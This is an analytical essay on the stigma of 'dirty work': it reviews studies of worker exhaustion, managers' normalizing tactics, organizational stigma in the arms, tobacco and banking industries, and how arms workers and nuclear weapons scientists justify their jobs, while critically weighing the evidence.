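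All the scales ran from 1 to 5. Each additional point of dirtiness was associated with 0.46 points more exhaustion. The difference was 0.59 points among workers with high self-consciousness and 0.33 among those with low self-consciousness, so even workers who cared little about others' opinions were more exhausted when their work was dirtier. Each additional point of exhaustion was associated with 0.72 points less job satisfaction, 0.45 less career satisfaction and 0.31 less life satisfaction.

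Stigma may not explain all of this exhaustion. The dirtiness scale covered experiences such as having to touch filthy things, which can exhaust people regardless of what outsiders think. The stronger link among self-conscious workers suggests that other people's opinions play some part, but that result fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers controlled for gender. They also measured dirtiness and exhaustion at the same time, so exhausted people may have rated their work as dirtier.

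The results for moral taint are even less clear. Morally dirty work was associated with exhaustion about as strongly as physically dirty work was (0.38 and 0.39 of a point). When Dust and colleagues tested each taint separately, the estimated difference made by self-consciousness was almost the same for moral taint (0.069) as for social taint (0.077), and larger for physical taint (0.110). Only the difference for social taint was statistically significant, and they suggested that this was because social taint depends more on reputation. Since the estimates are so similar for moral and social taint, and larger for physical taint, the study gives little reason to think that self-consciousness matters more for social taint than for the other two.

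University of Cincinnati's *Job stigma bringing you down?* (2025), a press release about the study, describes the less affected workers as having more "self-confidence". The questionnaire measured something narrower, with statements such as "I am concerned about what other people think of me", and did not distinguish between the opinions of colleagues and strangers. A firefighter who cares deeply about his crew's respect and ignores everyone else might agree strongly with that statement, although he is well protected by Ashforth and Kreiner's account.

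## What do managers do to make tainted work seem normal?

Managers can begin to normalize a tainted job (make it seem ordinary) at the job interview, and they usually decide what a newcomer sees and does in her first weeks. Colleagues can do little for her until she knows them and shares their view of the job. Researchers have mostly studied how workers themselves cope with stigma, but a few have examined how managers normalize the work.

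### Interviews with 54 managers

The main study is *Normalizing dirty work*, by Ashforth, Kreiner and colleagues (2007). The researchers interviewed 54 managers in 18 occupations. They chose occupations with physical taint (such as animal control), social taint (prison work) and moral taint (exotic entertainment), and included prestigious work such as personal-injury law. The interviews were exploratory, with no hypothesis to test, and the researchers sorted the answers into types of practice.

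The researchers found four ways that managers make tainted work seem normal: occupational ideologies, social buffers, confronting clients and the public, and defensive tactics. Ideologies and buffers were already part of the theory that Ashforth and Kreiner published in 1999, so finding them again is weaker support than if researchers who didn't know the theory had found them.

The managers were stigmatized too, and most had done the work they now supervised or still did it. When asked at social occasions what they did for a living, 60% of them answered plainly, 37% were vague and one lied, according to UPI (2007). HR Salon's *Somebody Has to Do It*, an article about the study, reports that 39 of the 54 managers said society misunderstood their occupation. They may well have been right, since few outsiders have watched an exterminator or a debt collector at work. But a manager could also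 claim that critics misunderstand the trade when they understand it well and still object to it.

### The four practices

Managers often passed on an occupational ideology as advice. A manager of animal control officers told every officer to find something they really liked about the job, such as placing a dog with a small child, because "there's a lot of bad aspects to this job". This is closer to refocusing than reframing, since the manager did not defend the bad aspects, though HR Salon's article presents it as reframing. A manager of debt collectors did reframe the work by saying that collectors were there to help customers out of financial difficulty and that customers thanked them once they realized this.

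Managers also relied on social buffers. Larsen's *To Normalize Dirty Work*, which summarizes the study for supervisors, gives the example of morticians' associations, whose meetings reassure embalmers that their work is normal.

Some managers confronted clients and the public. A chauffeur might refuse to let a client treat him as a servant, a lawyer might joke about being an ambulance chaser, and a car salesman might take extra care to be honest. The salesman's honesty removes part of what customers object to, while the lawyer's joke may win over a listener without changing the lawyer's methods.

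People who use defensive tactics mostly adapt to the stigma instead of trying to remove it. Vaast and Levina (2015), in *Speaking as one, but not speaking up*, reproduce the 2007 list of these tactics and look for them among retail bankers who used an online forum after the 2008 financial crisis. The table's examples about bankers come from that forum, and the others come from Larsen.

| Defensive tactic | What the person does | Example |
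|---|---|---|
| Avoiding | Keeps the stigma from coming up | A nurse at an abortion clinic says that she works at a "women's health center" |
| Gallows humour | Jokes darkly about the taint to relieve tension | Asked for a positive account of new banking rules, a banker suggests that things could have been worse, then adds that worse is due next year |
| Accepting | Puts up with what seems impossible to change | A banker claims never to have worried about what people think of the profession |
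| Social comparison | Compares the worker's position with a worse one | A manager reminds a worker that the last job, at a burger restaurant, paid less |
| Condemning condemners | Attacks the critics' right to criticize | Exterminators say that people look down on them until termites are destroying the house |
| Blaming clients or keeping apart from them | Holds clients responsible for the stigma | A banker blames the crisis on consumers who could not manage their debts |
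| Distancing from the role | Separates oneself from the stigmatized part of the work | A banker who can no longer keep everything in mind talks of playing the lottery |

The forum gives some idea of how workers respond to stigma without a manager's guidance. Vaast and Levina counted 466 uses of these and similar tactics. In 163 of them, bankers blamed somebody else, such as borrowers, politicians or subprime lenders. Reframing, recalibrating and refocusing together made up only 53.

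This fits the 2007 study's suggestion that groups acquire their shared defences largely through managers. However, the bankers' stigma was new, so they had had little time to develop an ideology, and people may complain more freely on a forum than at work. The bankers also did little to answer their critics. When the forum's administrators offered to collect members' comments on proposed regulations and send them to the regulator, members called the idea "fantastic" but contributed none.

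### From the job interview onwards

Ten years later, the same four researchers published *Congruence work in stigmatized occupations* (Ashforth, Kreiner and colleagues, 2017). They use "congruence work" to mean whatever managers do in the belief that it will help workers adjust to a tainted job and feel suited to it. An earlier conference version, *Managing Tainted Work* (Ashforth, Kreiner and colleagues, 2015), describes hour-long interviews with 54 managers in 18 occupations. The 2007 study has the same numbers, so the 2007 and 2017 articles probably draw on the same interviews and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

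When recruiting, managers looked for people who liked this kind of work and gave them a "stigma preview", a frank look at its worst side. One animal control agency asked candidates to watch a euthanasia from start to finish as part of the second interview. Its manager said that before the agency began doing this, a recruit might accept the job, arrive on Monday, find 25 dead dogs laid out and realize she could not do it.

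Once recruits had started, managers tried to rid them of stereotypes about the occupation and its clients. A new debt collector, for example, may need to learn to see a call from the debtor's side. Managers also taught newcomers how to deal with outsiders' attitudes, and introduced them to unpleasant tasks either gradually or all at once. The manager of an abortion clinic preferred to do this gradually. New staff toured the clinic when nothing was happening and at first dealt with patients but not directly with abortions. For two weeks, the manager kept them out of the room where the clinic treated women in later pregnancy.

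The animal control agency showed people the worst part of the job first, while the clinic showed it later. Both approaches can be honest. The clinic's recruits presumably knew that it performed abortions, so the clinic was only delaying a shock. It would have been concealing something if recruits had learned what the work was only after leaving another job for it.

Even after workers gained experience, managers protected them from the job's hazards and controlled which parts of the work the public saw, as morticians do when they lock the preparation room. Managers also made sure that workers had people who valued them. The manager of a drag cabaret said that everyone in the business had a "drag Mom", an older performer who mentored them. Senior performers adopted newcomers, many of whom had been disowned by their own relatives, into "families".

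### Does a frank preview help?

Showing recruits the worst of a job can help an employer, even though it may put some of them off. A recruit who cannot bear the work will probably leave anyway, after the employer has paid to train her. If she sees it beforehand, she can turn the job down, and if she accepts, she is less likely to be shocked. But watching a euthanasia, for example, doesn't inform her of the risk to her later earnings and employment. People who had done dirty work earned an average of 7% less a year in later jobs and spent longer unemployed than people who had not, according to the University of Florida's *'Dirty job' stigma costs workers $100k in earnings over career lifetime* (2026).

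Ruiz Munoz (2020), in *The influence of socialization, family and sex on newcomer outcomes*, tested previews and managers' framing among 348 new workers at a slaughterhouse in North Carolina. At the end of their first week, the workers rated how realistic their picture of the job had been. In later weeks, they reported whether their supervisor encouraged them to see the work positively, and they rated their own performance and mood. Ruiz Munoz also recorded which workers had left.

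Newcomers with a more realistic picture of the job were less likely to leave. The regression coefficient implies that the odds of leaving fell by about two-thirds for each one-unit increase in the realism score. (The dissertation's printed odds ratios are wrong, apparently because of a calculation error.) Supervisors' framing had no significant effect on turnover by itself. But where supervisors framed the work more positively, a realistic picture was more strongly associated with both staying and good self-rated performance. Encouragement may therefore help mainly people who already know what the job involves.

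Giving newcomers a realistic picture of the job did not significantly improve their mood, whether or not their supervisor framed the work positively. According to the theory, normalizing should make a stigmatized job easier to bear as well as keep people in it. However, the questionnaire asked about general feelings such as enthusiasm, not about shame or pride in the job. Having a relative who worked at the plant made no significant difference to any of the results.

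The study was not an experiment, and newcomers who already wanted to stay may have learned more about the job. Newcomers rated their knowledge after several days of training, including two half-days watching experienced workers, so the ratings may partly reflect what they had just seen. Workers who quit early could not rate their supervisors, and only 144 people answered the survey that measured performance and mood. Ruiz Munoz had managed the plant for two years, which gave the research good access but may have made some workers cautious. Still, the turnover result agrees with a 2012 study by Lopina, Rogelberg and Howell, which Ruiz Munoz cites. In that study, access to information about the job was the strongest predictor of whether newcomers to dirty work left.

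A frank preview of the job may also lead the most troubled candidates to turn it down. This is harmless if they only dislike blood, but if they think the work is wrong, the employer loses the people most likely to say so.

### What managers' own accounts leave out

The interviews provide much weaker evidence than the slaughterhouse study about whether these tactics work. Managers described their own practices, and the researchers did not measure whether employees felt better, stayed longer or worked well as a result. The 2017 article reports only that managers "perceive" their efforts as helping. Larsen adds that managers use many of the tactics without being aware of it, in which case interviews would miss some of them.

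The managers had also stayed in the trade long enough to run part of it, and most of the workers they knew well had stayed too. A recruit who hated the job and quit in the second week had little chance to influence their view of what helps people adjust.

In *It's Dirty Work but Someone Has to Do It*, an ethnographic study of correctional officers, Chenault and Collins (2019) found that new officers learned to manage stigma mainly through stories, and that officers mostly reframed the work. This evidence does not depend on managers' recollections, and it supports the claim that workplaces teach newcomers an ideology. It does not show whether the newcomers were better off for learning it.

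### Unfair contempt and fair objections

A manager who helps an embalmer put up with people's disgust harms nobody, but some stigma has good moral reasons behind it. Roca (2010), in *The Exercise of Moral Imagination in Stigmatized Work Groups*, points out that researchers have usually treated stigma as a psychological or social problem, and argues that employers should also help workers think about the ethics of their jobs. Roca uses "moral imagination" to mean the ability to notice what is morally at stake, see it from other people's positions and think of different ways to act.

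Roca suggests that employers give workers more autonomy, let them see the results of their work, and encourage them to tell one another about dilemmas they have faced. A psychiatric nurse who felt uneasy about sedating patients could then discuss when sedation is justified, as well as why nurses deserve more respect. Some workers might decide to leave. Roca's own example is that a person who rejects violence should avoid police work.

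Roca limits the argument to socially tainted jobs, because almost everyone agrees that society needs psychiatric nurses and police officers, and the dispute is about their methods. With morally tainted jobs, people disagree about whether the work should exist at all. That seems a reason for workers in these jobs to consider objections to their work more carefully, although their employers have more to lose if they do.

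Ashforth and the management scholar Anand also developed a model of how corruption comes to seem normal. According to University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual*, it becomes part of an organization's routine, members find justifications for it, and newcomers learn to accept it. Anand says that in most cases the behaviour "creeps up on people" who did not set out to be corrupt. In *Trusted to Deceive*, Jenkins and Delbridge adapted the model to VoiceTel, whose receptionists answered telephones for other businesses and hid from callers that they were not on the premises. Lying was a permanent part of the job, and the company made it seem normal.

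The justifications and training in this model closely resemble those managers use in honest trades. Gradual exposure can help a clinic worker get used to a procedure she supports, but it can also lead an honest recruit step by step into lying.

The debt-collection manager's answer can also be used in both ways. Suppose a new collector is upset because strangers call her a parasite. If she does help people get out of debt, it is kind and accurate to tell her so. But if she is upset because some of the people she calls don't owe the money, she learns from the same answer to ignore a fair objection. Her manager would have to check the accounts to find out whether they owe it, and none of the four practices includes that.

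## What happens when a whole company or industry is disapproved of?

*Against all odds* (Hudson, 2008) distinguishes event stigma from core stigma. Event stigma is disapproval that follows a single scandal or failure. For example, a debt-collection agency that has been chasing people who owe nothing can apologize and correct its records. Core stigma is disapproval of what an organization essentially is, and it comes from the organization's main product, routines or customers. A cigarette company can't address disapproval of cigarettes the way the agency can address its errors.

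### Why an apology is not enough

An apology works by separating an organization from something it did. If a clothing company's supplier employed children, the company can admit it, drop the supplier and dismiss the executive responsible. It can then keep selling clothes with less for critics to object to. Critics of a cigarette company object to its main business, which it can't drop in the same way. If it apologized for selling cigarettes and kept selling them, the apology would only confirm the charge. Hudson therefore called event stigma recoverable and core stigma nonrecoverable.

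An industry can acquire a core stigma slowly. *Discursive struggles and contested stigma extensions* (2025) follows media debate about the American tobacco industry from 1980 to 2016 and finds three phases, in which critics extended the stigma and wealthy companies resisted. The stigma was still only partial in 2016. Critics of other industries now compare them to tobacco, for example by calling sugar "the new tobacco".

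Core stigma also depends on who is judging. Hudson, Patterson and Dong (2025) explain in their overview of the field, *Organizational Stigma*, that an organization's audiences judge it differently. A peace group may think a missile manufacturer should not exist, while a defence ministry regards it as an essential supplier. Helms, Patterson and Hudson therefore argue in *Let's Not "Taint" Stigma Research With Legitimacy, Please* that an organization can be stigmatized and legitimate at the same time.

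Scholars often disagree about particular cases. In *The Power of Being Divisive*, the management scholar Roulet recalls a 2018 conference session where the main debate about each case was whether it was stigma at all. Investment banks after the 2008 financial crisis are hard to classify because the crisis was an event, but many critics blamed it on greed, which they considered inherent in banking.

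### How stigma reaches customers, suppliers and staff

People who deal with a stigmatized organization can come under suspicion themselves, which researchers call stigma transfer. Hudson and Okhuysen (2009), in *Not with a Ten-Foot Pole*, studied stigma transfer in men's bathhouses, businesses where men meet other men for sex. They used observation, archives and interviews from places with different attitudes to bathhouses.

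A bathhouse depends on customers, suppliers and regulators, who all take a risk by dealing with it. A customer might be recognized, a plumber might lose other work, and an official who approves a licence might face angry residents. If the risk is too great, they will stay away, and the bathhouse will close even if none of them personally objects to it. Hudson and Okhuysen found that bathhouses survived by avoiding attention and shielding these partners, and that their methods depended partly on how hostile their surroundings were. An owner in a hostile town, for example, has more reason to keep the entrance inconspicuous than one in a tolerant city.

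This kind of hiding reduces the harm that other people's disapproval does to the business, even if nobody changes their mind about bathhouses. The exterminator's suit did much the same for him.

Stigma can also make recruiting harder, even for a company that merely supplies the stigmatized industry. Durand, Mawdsley and Paolella (2025), in *I'm not working for you!*, studied American corporate law firms. When a firm added a fossil-fuel client, it hired proportionally fewer graduates of leading law schools. Firms could offset this by doing more pro bono work (free work for people or causes that cannot pay) or by taking on more clients from other industries. The result fits better with graduates turning the firm down than with the firm wanting different lawyers for its new client. If the firm's needs had changed, it is hard to see why pro bono work would make a difference.

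### Arms companies that also make something else

Companies in the same stigmatized industry can face different amounts of disapproval. Vergne (2012), in *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations*, examined the global arms industry from 1996 to 2007 and found that companies attracted less disapproval if they also belonged to other categories. Vergne argues that a mixed business dilutes attention to the stigma. If a missile maker also makes airliners, for example, many people will think of it as an aircraft manufacturer and think about the missiles less often.

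If Vergne is right, two companies with identical arms businesses can receive different amounts of criticism because of what else they sell, even though their weapons would do the same harm or good. This claim goes further than saying that companies that sell fewer weapons deserve less criticism.

Managers can change these associations through the industries they enter and the customers they sell to. But they don't control which categories the public notices, and Vergne found that the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed this for the arms industry. Diversifying also has a drawback, because it reduced admirers' approval of a company as well as critics' disapproval.

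Researchers in this field measure disapproval by how much, or how harshly, the press condemns a company's arms business. For example, in *How Common Owners Contain the Costs of Media Disapproval in Controversial Industries*, DesJardine, Sadri Karami and Samei (2025) studied 151 arms manufacturers with shares traded in the United States, using data that began in 2000. They searched 93 news outlets for articles that contained both a word of disapproval, such as "condemn" or "corrupt", and a military word. They read all 4,386 results and kept the 2,827 that matched one of six negative stereotypes of the arms industry, including one that accused a company of "shameful war profiteering". They did not count complaints about pollution or poor profits. A second person recoded a tenth of the articles and agreed in 93% of cases.

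That comes to fewer than two critical articles per company per year, in an industry whose hundred largest firms sold $592 billion of arms in 2021. The low number supports Vergne's point that disapproval is not automatic. It also shows a limit of the measure, which counts critical articles about individual companies and so misses people's unpublished disapproval of the arms trade as a whole.

### Selling the tainted business

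A company can also leave the stigmatized industry, wholly or in part. *Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries* (Durand and Vergne, 2015) found that arms companies were more likely to sell off arms assets after attacks in the media. Attacks on the company itself had the largest effect, followed by attacks on competitors in the same branch of the industry, then attacks on arms companies in other branches. A rifle maker, for example, would react more to criticism of another rifle maker than of a naval shipyard.

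Durand and Vergne attribute this to such companies' reluctance to advertise that they belong to a tainted industry. Defending the arms trade in public would advertise it, whereas a sale removes the reason for the attack. But a sale does not necessarily reduce the number of weapons, because the factory goes on producing them under another name unless the buyer closes it.

When one company retreats, it can also make things worse for the rest of its industry. Ben Slimane, Chaney and colleagues (2025), in *Scapegoating in Stigma Construction*, found this in the history of absinthe, a strong spirit that several countries banned in the early twentieth century. Some of the groups under attack repositioned themselves to avoid becoming scapegoats, and critics then concentrated on those that remained.

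In 2000, the American gunmaker Smith & Wesson agreed to stricter safety measures for the sale and use of its handguns. President Clinton hoped that "other responsible members" of the industry would follow, while Smith & Wesson's rivals feared more regulation.

DesJardine and colleagues asked whether common owners, investors who hold shares in several companies in one industry, try to prevent such concessions. If a single arms company gives way to its critics, these investors may lose money on all the others. After critical coverage of a company, large shareholders in its competitors increased their stakes in it. Over the next two years, companies in which they bought more shares moved away from the arms business less, judging by the value of the military and civilian businesses those companies bought and sold.

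The effects were small. DesJardine and colleagues calculate that each additional critical article brought in about $2.55 million from the investors of each competitor, but they used the logarithm of the number of articles, so that figure corresponds to multiplying the coverage by about 2.7. Doubling the coverage would bring in about $1.8 million, while the average company was worth $9.8 billion. The indirect link between criticism and staying in arms, through share purchases, was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

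Nearly all of the extra buying came from index investors, who hold a broad range of shares to match the market. DesJardine and colleagues think these investors intervene because they cannot easily leave an industry. But an index fund buys many of its shares by formula, so its purchases are weak evidence that it wants to influence a particular company. The study is some evidence that shareholders keep companies in stigmatized industries, but not that they do so intentionally.

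### New names, professional standards and good causes

Renaming is usually cheaper than selling a business. Tattooists switched from "parlours" to "studios", and the parent company of the cigarette maker Philip Morris became Altria in 2003. A new name can help with people who don't know the old one, but it gives an informed critic no reason to reconsider. Tattooists changed other things too, so it is hard to say how much the new word helped.

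An event-by-event comparison of the histories of American cosmetic surgery and tattooing suggests that founding industry-wide professional organizations was integral to changing public opinion of both. This makes sense, because a professional body can set standards for everyone and negotiate with regulators, while a single tattooist with clean needles can do little for the reputation of tattooing.

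Since both trades succeeded, comparing them cannot show how often the same approach fails. The approach probably works best when people object to how a trade operates rather than to its existence. Tattooists could reduce the risk of infection and still sell tattoos, but cigarette makers cannot remove the main danger from cigarettes. Still, many people once objected to tattoos themselves, and tattooists never stopped making them. Hudson's word "nonrecoverable" is therefore too strong for some core stigmas, which can fade if the public changes its mind about the product.

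Companies also spend money on good causes, with mixed results. Sadri (2023), in *An Audience-Based Perspective on Firms' CSR and Stakeholder Disapproval in Stigmatized Contexts*, studied 119 companies in the American defence industry. Spending on social responsibility lowered disapproval among some groups that deal with or judge a company and raised it among others, and the effect also varied with the type of spending. A company that looked only at the average might wrongly conclude that its spending had no effect.

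Donations may provoke hostility partly because critics see them as attempts to buy approval. When the private prison company GEO Group arranged to put its name on a Florida university's football stadium, opponents called the stadium "Owlcatraz", after the university's owl mascot and the prison at Alcatraz. The gift drew new attention to the company's prisons and brought the university into the dispute.

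### When disapproval helps

A few organizations have gained from their bad reputation. Helms and Patterson (2014), in *Eliciting Acceptance for 'Illicit' Organizations*, studied the promoters of mixed martial arts, a combat sport that critics attacked as ugly, lawless and harmful. They argue that stigma can lead to wider acceptance. This is not so surprising for a fighting sport, since some people who hear that the fights are brutal will want to watch them.

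Roulet's *Sins for some, virtues for others* reports a less expected result among investment banks. When a company first sells shares to the public, it invites several banks to manage the sale as a syndicate. Roulet examined 5,147 such invitations, for 3,503 share sales between 2007 and 2011, and the press coverage of 28 banks that received nearly 90% of the leading roles. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Beneficial wrongdoing* (2018), he measured disapproval by calculating how closely about 70,000 articles from three American newspapers associated each bank with 204 words for greed, violence, secrecy and risk-taking, such as "shameless", "vicious", "dubious" and "casino".

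After controlling for size, past performance and other differences, Roulet found that banks with more hostile coverage were more likely to receive invitations in the following months. He also interviewed bankers and the people who dealt with them, and concluded that corporate clients shared many of the banks' values and took the criticism as a sign that a bank followed the norms of its profession and would serve them well. A chief executive about to sell shares may want a bank whose ruthlessness might appall newspaper readers. In an earlier article, *Qu'il est bon d'être méchant!* (2015), Roulet found that banks had more prestige among their peers when the press attacked them more.

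Clients may have had other reasons for their choice. Roulet gives the example of a 2009 report in which Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, criticized the bonuses at nine big banks. Invitations to those banks rose sharply afterwards. But all nine had received government rescue money, and in 2009 a client might have preferred a bank that the government was unlikely to let fail.

If Roulet's explanation is right, disapproval should help a company only when the critics object to something its clients want, or at least don't mind. Clients who like an aggressive bank would presumably avoid one that the press had caught cheating its own clients. The company must also depend more on those clients than on its critics. This is often true of an investment bank, which doesn't need the goodwill of most newspaper readers. It is less true of an arms manufacturer when the critics are politicians,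 who help decide what the government buys.

Cambridge Judge Business School quotes Roulet's study as also concluding, more broadly, that regulating such behaviour is "doomed to fail in its current state". The evidence does not support this, because Roulet measured newspaper criticism, which costs a bank nothing if its clients ignore it. A fine or a ban would cost the bank money whatever its clients thought.

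Outside hostility can also strengthen a company internally. Roulet writes in *The Power of Being Divisive* that big firms under public scrutiny often build a robust culture by making staff feel they are right and everybody else is wrong. The company then buffers its employees against social disapproval, although such a culture could also make them less willing to listen to fair criticism. This culture does less to attract recruits. By 2018, some graduates were avoiding investment banks in favor of technology companies and start-ups.

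## How do people who build weapons justify it?

When Tommy Jensen and Johan Sandström studied a large Swedish arms company, they had trouble finding the robust culture that Roulet saw in big firms under attack. For *Dirty work as seriality* (2016), they interviewed five of the company's employees and five people at two small pornography firms, each twice, three to six months apart. They chose people whose occupations carry no stigma in other industries. The arms workers were an assembler, an IT administrator, a market communicator, a senior communicator and a senior market manager.

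### Arguments from a Swedish arms company

The company had to follow the government's export rules, and the senior market manager saw this as "the guarantee that we do not do anything wrong", morally as well as legally. The assembler said, "What matters is what the customer does with it". In Ashforth and Kreiner's terms, both men neutralized the stigma by leaving the moral judgement to others, the manager to the state and the assembler to the customer.

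The arms workers also infused the job with value by saying the company's products defend people and borders. The senior communicator added that the industry generates new technology for Sweden. This argument is an example of refocusing because it leaves out what the weapons do. The IT administrator didn't try to distance himself from the product. "We are all part of it," he said, and he included the secretaries.

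One of the pornography workers used two of the same arguments. She pointed out that all her firm's films went through a review, and she said the parcels she handled were only numbers and prices to her. Workers in almost any lawful trade can evidently appeal to the rules or to somebody else's responsibility. The claim about defending people is specific to weapons, so it is more informative if it is true.

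Mostly, though, the workers avoided the subject. *Normal Deviants and Erving Goffman* (Jensen and Sandström, 2015) gives more examples, apparently from the same twenty interviews. The market communicator, whose friends called her "the gun dealer", told only the acronym of the parent company to strangers, who rarely wanted to admit they didn't recognize it and so stopped asking. She doubted her grandmother knew which industry she worked in. The assembler used technical jargon to steer conversations elsewhere. The IT administrator hid his employer's name when he travelled, partly because he feared terrorists, so not all of this concealment came from shame.

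The workers reported few bad experiences when they revealed their employer. The assembler had never had to discuss why he worked with guns. Concealment may have protected them, or they may have overestimated other people's hostility, but workers who hide their employer have little chance to find out which.

### "Isolated but not alone"

Moral taint did not draw these workers together as Ashforth and Kreiner expected. None had received training in dealing with the stigma. The senior communicator could not remember a single conversation about it at work. When the researchers asked the assembler whether the union had raised it, he replied, "Why should they? At least they allow me to be a member!"

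Jensen and Sandström explain this with seriality, a concept from the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. People waiting at a bus stop form a series because the same timetable constrains them but they have no common purpose. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young later applied the idea to women, who face shared constraints without necessarily sharing an identity. She described members of a series as "isolated but not alone". The arms workers fit this description because each dreads the same question at a party and answers it without help. A series can become a group if its members discover a common interest, for instance when they face an injustice, and the group can later dissolve.

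A study of five people at one company cannot show that the arms industry as a whole lacks an ideology. Jensen and Sandström also left out top managers and the people who control the core technology. The market communicator guessed that product developers had different conversations over coffee.

She also said her work became easier to talk about once she realized, "with the help of the company", that it defends people and does not create conflicts. She had never discussed this with colleagues, but she had noticed how they justified working there. An occupational ideology can apparently spread this way, without training or open discussion. The five workers gave similar arguments, which suggests that a thin ideology had spread among them.

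### Livermore's weapons designers

The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California designs nuclear weapons. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former anti-nuclear activist, began studying its scientists in the 1980s, after he debated one of them at a high school and liked him. He had no security clearance and could enter little more than the cafeteria, so he lived with employees, went to their churches, joined the laboratory's sports teams and interviewed anyone who agreed to talk.

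In *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, Gusterson recalls that the scientists he studied largely agreed that their work was justified because nuclear weapons prevent war and will never be used. Some thought it more ethical than making napalm or land mines. More of them were liberal than conservative, and most were active Christians. Few had joined in order to build bombs, and they mentioned the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork and the supercomputers. Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, reports Gusterson's example of a former Vietnam protester who finished his studies when physicists had few jobs to choose from. He reasoned that conventional weapons would actually kill people, while nuclear ones would save lives by strengthening deterrence.

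Life at the laboratory reinforced this view. Gusterson's book *Nuclear Rites* (1996) describes how secrecy made the scientists a "privileged but somewhat isolated elite" with strong group loyalty (reprinted in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Working with Secrets*). Employees could not discuss their projects even with their spouses. Nuclear tests also bound them together. A leading designer might spend 18 months preparing for one with a large team, working 80-hour weeks near the end.

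According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), Gusterson thought a successful test also made deterrence feel reliable to the scientists. If so, they inferred too much. A test shows that a bomb explodes as its designers predicted, but it is no evidence of what a frightened government will do with one.

People could share a justification without discussing it. Scientist after scientist told Gusterson that he was lucky to have found them because, unlike their colleagues, they thought about the ethics of the work. He concluded that the laboratory gave them no place to talk about it together. There was at least one exception. *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research* (Brown, 1989) describes how Catholic scientists at Livermore, where Brown also worked, persuaded the local bishop to start a series of meetings on nuclear ethics with clergy and academics. Almost 100 people attended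 the seventh meeting, at a time when the laboratory employed more than 8,000.

Livermore's stronger culture may have several causes. Gusterson mainly studied people who designed the weapons, while most of the Swedish workers did jobs they could have done at any manufacturer. Unlike a bookkeeper, who can tell herself that she only does the accounts, a bomb designer has to justify building the bomb. Secrecy also left Livermore's scientists with few people to talk to except one another.

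Livermore also faced organized opposition. In 1982, police arrested more than 1,200 of 3,000 demonstrators there. Brown wrote that walking past protesters made him think harder about the ethics of his work and strengthened his convictions. This fits Sartre's account of how a series becomes a group. The Swedish workers had no protesters at their gates. The studies' methods also differed. Gusterson found many of his interviewees through their colleagues' recommendations, so he was more likely to meet people with friends at the laboratory than isolated ones.

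### Does deterrence justify the work?

MIT Technology Review's reviewer complained that Gusterson described the scientists' beliefs without judging whether they were right. In a 2008 interview with the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, Gusterson said that the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called the belief that the weapons will never be used a form of denial. Lifton's diagnosis does not settle whether the belief is true.

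The scientists argue that nuclear weapons make a major war too destructive to start, so the people who build them save lives. The best objection is that their work makes war less likely but could make it far worse, because a designer cannot rely on deterrence and also be certain that the bomb will never be used. Brown himself accepted the premise of this objection when he quoted the political scientist Joseph Nye, who wrote that weapons deter nobody if there is "absolutely no possibility" of their use.

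A defender can reply that the gamble is still worth taking. Brown argued that every year without a major war between the superpowers added to the evidence that deterrence works, and by 1989 he counted 43 years of success. That record is weaker evidence than it looks. The chance of getting through 43 years without a nuclear war would be about 96% if the risk were 0.1% a year, and still about 65% if the risk were 1%. Since 43 years of peace would be likely in either case, the record does little to distinguish a fairly safe policy from one ten times as dangerous. It is also impossible to observe how those years would have gone without the weapons.

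Even if deterrence works, it may not require much new design. Robert McNamara, a former American defence secretary, thought a few hundred warheads would be enough, "say five hundred at most". Brown preferred what he called dynamic deterrence, in which a country keeps modernizing its weapons so that an enemy never sees an advantage in striking first. A weapons designer's career depends much more on Brown's version than on McNamara's. Brown argued that modernization also makes weapons safer and better able to survive an attack, but admitted that some advances, such as missiles with several independently aimed warheads, had made the balance less stable.

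Weapons can also outlast the reason for building them. The historian Hamblin (2016) points out in *Scientists who Collaborate with the Military* that the scientists who built the first atomic bombs typically said they did so to deter Hitler. The United States then used the bombs against Japan.

### Laws, voters and customers

One objection to the Swedish manager's appeal to export rules is that laws can permit wrongs. Critics of his company mostly objected to exports that the government had approved. Calling the rules a guarantee assumes that the government had judged correctly, which the critics doubted.

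A more modest version of his argument is better. A licensing authority can find out things about a foreign army that a marketing manager in Sweden cannot, and it answers to an elected government. Its approval is therefore some evidence that a sale is acceptable. The strength of that evidence depends on how carefully the authority checks buyers and how often it refuses them.

Brown also claimed a public mandate, but his came from elections rather than the silent approval of Hughes's "good people". He argued that Americans had repeatedly elected governments that promised a strong defence, and that the protesters were a small minority. He conceded that this was "more of a populist than an ethical justification", but it does answer the complaint that weapons scientists impose their own preferences on the country.

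The laboratories may have influenced the public's view, however. Hugh DeWitt, a Livermore physicist and internal critic who had never designed a weapon, wrote in *At Peace With the Bomb* (1989) that the laboratories' managers went to Washington to sell ideas for new weapons and opposed treaties to limit testing.

Brown answered this kind of criticism with cases in which Livermore had told the government what it did not want to hear. Its experts concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit on the size of nuclear tests, while the Reagan administration alleged likely violations. But Brown also described the case of Roy Woodruff, who ran the weapons design programme and thought that two colleagues had given policymakers too optimistic a picture of a planned X-ray laser. His managers preferred that he not write to correct it, and he resigned his position. Voters could hardly have decided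 soundly about the laser if the people advising their government had been wrong, and people in the countries where the bombs would fall had no vote.

The assembler's view that the customer is responsible has a long history. According to Hamblin, many scientists after the Second World War denied responsibility for what nonscientists did with their research. Critics can answer that a maker shares responsibility for uses that anyone could foresee. The defender's best reply is that one assembler knows little about where a gun goes and has no control over it. That reply is weaker for the managers who choose the markets and for anyone who learns where the guns went, such as the IT administrator, who knew that some of them were in use in Iraq.

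### "Going full tilt"

An engineer at Los Alamos, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, had moral doubts before she took the job. In an interview that the Los Alamos Study Group reproduces, she justified the work by pointing to rival countries: "The Russians are going full tilt. The Chinese are going full tilt." She added that those countries lacked her Christian ethics. AI companies now use a similar argument about their rivals.

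She was claiming both that the weapons will exist whatever she does and that they are safer in American hands. Gusterson heard the second claim from most of the scientists he knew, who trusted Western countries with nuclear weapons and thought other countries too unstable to have them. He objected that the United States is the only country to have used them in war.

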